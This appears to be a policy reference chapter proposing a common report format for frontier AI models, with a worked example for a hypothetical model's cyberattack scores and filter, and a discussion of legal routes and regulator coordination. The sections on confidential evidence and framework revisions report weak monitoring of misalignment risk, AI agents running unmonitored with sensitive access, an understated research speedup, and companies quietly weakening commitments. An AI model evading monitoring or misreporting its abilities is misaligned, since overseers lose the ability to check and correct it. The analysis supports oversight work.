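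|---|---|
| Ability measured | Breaking into a simulated company network |
| Version tested | The release version, with and without its filter on cyber requests |
| Size of the test | 40 networks, with five attempts at each; a network counts if any attempt succeeds |
| Model alone, no filter | 6 of 40, or 15% (likely range 7% to 29%) |
| Model directed by a person with basic training, no filter | 18 of 40, or 45% (likely range 31% to 60%) |
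| Model directed by a person with basic training, filter on | 5 of 40, or 13% (likely range 5% to 26%) |
| Comparison | People with the same training and no AI: 4 of 40, or 10% |
| Threshold set beforehand | 50%, for the model alone or with a person |
| Main limitations | No security staff defended the networks, and more skilled attackers might do better |

This table is more informative than a statement that the model scored below the company's threshold. That statement would be true, but the likely range for a model directed by a person extends to 60%, because 40 networks are too few for a precise result. Northgate AI could reasonably treat the threshold as reached and rely on the filter, which brings the score close to what people achieve without AI. It would then have to explain in Item 6 where the filter applies. If it also offered some customers a version without the filter, the 13%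 score would not describe the risk from that version.

The two unfiltered scores also show why the split in Item 4 helps. Under the state definition, the most relevant figure is the 15% for the model alone, while the EU would also want the 45%. Northgate AI publishes both in every market, so readers don't have to work out which definition it used.

Under Item 7, the company lists each risk from Item 4 whether or not an outsider tested for it:

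| Risk | Evaluator | Access and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | A government institute | 10 working days in January 2027, with filters off; unpaid |
| Cyberattacks directed by people, and attacks by the model alone | A university laboratory | 20 working days, January 11 to February 5, 2027, with filters off; paid by Northgate AI |
| Other serious crimes by the model alone | None | The company ran its own tests only |
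| Loss of control | None | The company advertised for 20 working days in late 2026 and found no qualified evaluator |

A general claim that "independent experts tested Lapwing 2 before release" would have hidden the two gaps. The table also shows that the evaluators had different amounts of time, which could matter if the government institute found nothing wrong.

### What the annexes would add

Each annex adds something different to these two items:

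| Annex | Addition to the test results | Addition to outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois | The same summary in a machine-readable format | The same summary in a machine-readable format |
| EU, public | Results for harmful manipulation and any other systemic risks, in summary | A summary of any outside tests for those risks |
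| EU, confidential | Detailed methods and scoring, how testers drew out the model's full ability, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Available reports from the evaluators, why the company chose them, and reasons for any missing evaluation |

The California and New York annexes would be almost empty for these items, and should be marked to show that this is deliberate. A company reading IOSCO's Part II in 1998 could not tell whether a country had no extra requirements or had not listed them. A dated entry reading "nothing further" would show that a state had none, as long as the state kept the entry current.

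If every core item had numbered fields like those in the Lapwing 2 tables, developers could put the same fields into a data file, and Illinois could accept that file without designing its own format. Researchers could then collect the likely range for every model's cyber score in a few minutes, though they would still have to check that the developers had used the same test.

The EU annex would be by far the longest. In the confidential part of Item 7, Northgate AI would have to explain why 10 working days, half the time in the Code's example, were enough for the weapons tests. For loss of control, it would have to show that it had started looking for an evaluator early enough. In METR's example, a developer that cannot find an evaluator treats its own risk assessment as less certain and allows a larger safety margin. Northgate AI could do the same and state the larger margin here.

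In the confidential part, the company would also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months (Item 3) and describe its security measures in detail (Item 6). This part would keep the core numbering so that an official at the AI Office could compare the public and confidential answers and notice any conflicts.

Later updates would use the same item numbers. If researchers found a way around Lapwing 2's filter in May 2027, Northgate AI would revise Items 5, 6 and 8, record the date and reason in Item 9, and send the update to the AI Office. The states would not require a new report, but the company could publish the revised items on the page with its state report so that readers in California would not keep relying on the 13% score.

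## Getting regulators to accept a common AI report, and what could prevent it

A developer could publish a report like the one for Lapwing 2 now, but it would save little work unless regulators accepted it as meeting their own rules. They could do much of this without new legislation, because existing laws leave the format of a model report mostly open. It is harder to say who would bring the regulators together and whether the report would tell readers enough.

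The comparison with the IOSCO standards is this reference's own and does not appear in any of the proposals described below. The closest is Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), which proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a fixed structure for summaries of risk tests and that other governments agree on "minimum contents" for them. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a summary written for Brussels and decide whether the tests met its own requirements. Christoph adds that this would not need full mutual recognition, a distinction IOSCO also drew in 1998.

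### State clauses on federal standards

A clause in California's SB 53 appears to already offer a way to get a common report accepted. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer that follows that document then counts as complying with state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described this as a safe harbor for federal standards similar to or stricter than "the standards under SB 53", which suggests that one federal document could replace everything the act requires. OpenAI welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press, an online magazine.

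The SB 53 clause on federal compliance applies only to incident reporting. In the statute's text, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, the federal document must set requirements for "critical safety incident reporting", and a developer that follows it complies only with "this section", which deals with incidents. The duty to publish model reports is in the section before it. Even if Congress copied SB 53 word for word, this clause would not let a company drop its California model report.

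New York's clause has the same limit. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as a power to approve federal laws or guidance "as alternative standards for incident reporting". A developer that uses an approved alternative must still send the state copies of its incident reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

The clauses are still a good model for drafting. In California, a developer must declare that it will follow the federal document, and it breaks state law if it then fails to. The state can therefore use another government's text and still enforce it. A short amendment could extend the clause to model reports. The legislature would also have to remove the word "federal" to accept an international template directly. Otherwise, a federal agency would first have to adopt the template, though it could do so in a guidance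 document.

The state laws prescribe no headings and let developers put the required information in a larger document, so a company could use the common format in all three states now without such a clause. State officials could also say publicly that a complete common report, with their annex, contains what their act requires, though this would not bind a court. Wolff criticized this kind of informal acceptance in 2001 because companies might not know about it, but a handful of large AI developers with their own lawyers would know.

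California would probably need to create a new exemption from its public records law before companies would send it a confidential supplement to a model report. The state already exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and certain employee reports, but its list does not include such a supplement.

### Three ways to comply in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice, meeting a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has to rely on the third option.

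According to METR's summary, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, secure their models and report incidents, while the Code adds the report at each model's release. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has to convince the Commission that it has done the work the Act requires, and a common report would be obvious evidence. Suppose Northgate AI had not signed. It could send the Commission its Lapwing 2 report, including the confidential part and the EU annex, with a table showing which item addresses which legal duty. Northgate AI would not know in advance whether the Commission would ask for more. Guidance naming the common report as an acceptable format would remove some of that uncertainty.

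The Code determines what the report must contain for companies that signed it, but the AI Office could publish a template that follows the numbering of the common core. The Commission has already published a template for incident reports. The AI Office could discuss a draft in the taskforce of signatories it chairs, which is meant to keep their use of the Code consistent. Adding or dropping a requirement would mean revising the Code, which according to Christoph is due for review every two years.

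A harmonised standard would give companies more certainty but would take longer. Christoph notes that the European standards bodies' current work for the AI Act mainly covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not general-purpose models.

None of these routes would let the AI Office rely on another government's review in place of its own. Allowing that would probably require an amendment to the Act. An EU directive did allow it for share prospectuses, but only among member states.

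### A national law in the United States

Congress could replace the state reports with a single national one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would create a single set of federal rules on transparency, outside audits, incidents and catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Those duties would include model cards, a kind of model report.

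Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act and the other House bill that would override state laws will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

A national law would help with a common report if it used the shared items and left room for annexes. But most federal proposals would also stop states from asking for more. A draft from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic gave Congress its own draft bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act that was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz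 says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

| Place | What officials could do now | What would probably need new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Announce that a complete common report meets their act | Let a federal or international document replace the state report; receive a protected confidential part |
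| EU | Publish the common format as a template; accept it as evidence from companies outside the Code | Rely on another government's review |
| US federal government | Publish a voluntary format | Require a report nationally; override the state laws |

### Who could bring the regulators together

IOSCO could assign the drafting of its 1998 disclosure standards to a committee of its members, but regulators of frontier AI seem to have no similar association. Three existing groups could convene them, but none appears to have a mandate to write a template that regulators would have to accept.

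The OECD has the most experience, with a working questionnaire, a public register and staff to run both. But the G7 asked it to monitor a voluntary code, and its reports cover companies, not models. The G7 could widen that assignment. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, based on research in 2024, recommended a similar step, in which the G7 would specify the form and content of the documents its code calls for.

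The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, is better suited to the technical work. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026 and has promised to produce documents on best practice. Most of the institutes test models and do research but do not enforce reporting laws, so the network could write good reporting items but could not put them into force.

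Both the network and the G7 also face the problem of who represents the United States. Ontario and Quebec had their own seats in IOSCO's working party because they regulated their own securities markets. California, New York and Illinois have similarly passed their own AI reporting laws, but the federal government takes the American seat in international bodies. It has no public reporting law of its own and has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The three states would therefore be represented by a government that opposes their laws.

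A small group could avoid this. The AI Office, the three states' responsible offices and South Korea's science ministry could draft the core themselves, ask the institutes for technical help, and ask the OECD to host the reports. They could adopt the result as a recommendation, as IOSCO did, and each would then use its own powers to apply it. The US federal government might object to states working with foreign regulators, which is perhaps the most likely reason the plan would fail.

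The group could build on existing work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, much as IOSCO's 1991 survey compared national rules for prospectuses. The paper finds that the nine largely agree that a developer should write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. They disagree on which models and harms to cover. This is some progress since 2024, when Partnership on AI reported that a lack of consensus on managing AI risks was holding back common documents.

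### Would it repeat the accounting problem?

The best argument against a common report now is that AI testing has no agreed rules of measurement. In 1998 two companies could answer the same disclosure item and still report different profits for the same business because their accounting differed. Test scores are at least as sensitive to method. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. A developer that gives it one attempt per network would report a score of about 10%, while one that gives it five attempts and counts any success would report about 41%, if the attempts are independent.

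Christoph replies that a common format does not require common methods. Developers can keep testing in different ways as long as they describe what they did in the same terms. Under the outline's Item 5, for example, they would report the number of attempts. The item could also borrow the idea of reconciliation from accounting. A developer that makes five attempts already has the data to calculate a score for single attempts, so it could publish both scores with little extra work.

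That conversion works for simple differences, but not between two companies that built different simulated networks, or between a team that spent a month drawing out a model's best performance and one that spent a day. The lack of common tests is also more damaging here than the lack of common accounting was for securities. Most of a prospectus was useful without common accounting, since a reader could still learn who owned the company, what it made and whom it sold to. In a model report, the comparable facts are the name, release date and intended uses, which developers already publish, and much of the rest depends on tests.

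Regulators would therefore need a second project on measurement, like the one IOSCO had with the accounting committee. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have proposed an EU task force on evaluation standards to work towards valid, reproducible results that regulators in other countries could reuse. Christoph, who describes the proposal, warns that there are few qualified evaluators. Waiting for this work would delay the common report for years, so it makes more sense to adopt the format first and tell readers not to rank models by scores from different tests.

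### When the important evidence is confidential

Companies will keep some evidence out of any public report, and reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 suggest that the missing evidence can change what a reader should conclude. Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report on its models and has let METR read a fuller version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the August 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic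 had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any of it, but did neither.

A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the same August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested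 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the speedup, to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that the report is meant to reduce. A common template can't remove this conflict, but it can show readers how much evidence was withheld.

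In its reviews, METR already keeps the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. Its November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The common report's Item 9 could require the same statement from any outsider who has seen the confidential part.

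The case of the factor of two suggests that a company should also express the same degree of certainty in both parts, even if it gives the evidence in only one. If it says in the confidential part that a model has plausibly passed a threshold, it should say so in the public part too. Officials at the AI Office could check this if both parts used the same item numbers.

A reviewer's statement is only as credible as the reviewer is independent. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since October 2026, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because some METR staff have close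 social ties to people at AI companies, METR shares office space with some of those people, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time.

METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR is independent. But Gyges is right that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Legislators could better protect outside reviewers' independence by giving them a right of access, as Illinois will do for its auditors in 2028.

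### Keeping the list up to date

IOSCO took eleven years to agree on its list, but AI developers can change their tests several times a year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, makes a related complaint, that California's law "lacks updateability". The state agency that recommends changes each year cannot make them itself. ARI wants federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

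A negotiated list of disclosure items can last if it covers subjects that stay relevant. Form 20-F still has its original ten items after 27 years, although the SEC has added many others around them. A model report will need to name the dangers a company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it used, even if the tests change. The drafters could leave recommended tests and scoring rules to a technical group that revises them yearly, and review the core list every two years, together with the EU Code.

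Frequent revision has its own drawback, because readers may not notice what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured this for the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. It collected every public version it could find from the twelve developers with such a framework, along with each company's account of its revisions.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty, or how strongly the company had bound itself. For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of what had changed. Zhu found that for 252 of the 392 material changes in those pairs (64%), someone who read only that account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention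 even the general kind of commitment involved.

Excluding newly added commitments, three quarters of the changes across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated something. Companies did not identify 70% of these in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

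These numbers call for some caution because Claude models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no other person independently repeated Zhu's judgements. When two further models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But the main percentages moved by only a few points. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose.

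California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a general description, such as saying that its safeguard requirements are now more flexible. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would also work. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two.

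The outline in the previous section requires only "a dated list of changes", which is too loose on this evidence. In Item 9, the company should give the old and new answers for each changed field and say whether its commitment became stronger or weaker. In Item 8, it should name the exact version of the framework it followed. A register should keep every earlier file, because Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a framework's text but kept the same web address or version label.

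### Few companies and small savings

The EU Code's drafters estimate that its safety chapter covers only 5 to 15 companies, while over 1,100 companies reported to the SEC in 1999. One public document can already satisfy all three state laws, so under present rules a common report would save the companies covered by the Code very little drafting.

The savings would grow if more governments required reports. CSIS describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and South Korea already makes developers submit their risk results to a ministry. Christoph expects that without a shared format, a company's compliance staff will end up preparing five different packages. Governments can also agree on a format more easily before each has trained its officials on its own form. Even if no more governments required reports, a shared format would make the existing ones easier to compare.

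Agreement should be easier with so few companies, and all of them could try a draft on a real model before the regulators settled the text. But such a small group, which knows far more about the models than the regulators do, could shape the items to suit itself. Companies have already objected to ranking or scoring the OECD reports. The drafters should also invite people who use the reports, such as outside researchers, because they have the opposite interest.

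### A minimum or a maximum

Companies may come to treat a uniform list as everything they need to disclose. Anthropic's August risk report includes information that no public item in the state laws requires. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes several examples, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. If a company only had to complete nine items, its lawyers would probably advise it to leave such episodes out, and it might do so.

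Securities law deals with this through a general duty to disclose material facts, which the state AI laws lack. A common report could adapt such a duty from the EU Code by requiring any other information a reader would need to understand how the model changes the overall risk. Regulators would have to enforce it, since a general clause alone rarely gets a company to volunteer bad news.

Boilerplate is harder to prevent. A developer can answer Item 8 with a page of careful prose that would fit any model, as many companies do with risk factors. The outline uses numbers, named versions and explicit "none" answers wherever it can because they leave less room for vague writing. But even a long, specific report can fail to justify its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research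 was very low. A template can require a company to give its reasons, but someone still has to judge whether they are good.

Negotiation also tends to remove the more demanding items. According to CSIS, early versions of New York's act required outside evaluation, as did California's bill for part of 2025, but neither final law does. A common core would probably lose that requirement too, and perhaps the requirement to publish reasons for release. National annexes would limit this loss, because the EU could keep its requirement for outside evaluators even if nobody else wanted it.

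That protection disappears if Congress adopts the common items as the national standard and forbids states to add to them. IOSCO could not take away any member's power to ask for more, so its list remained a minimum. Regulators who want an AI list to remain a minimum too would have to keep it separate from any deal over federal preemption. Some developers, however, may support common items mainly because they hope for that deal.
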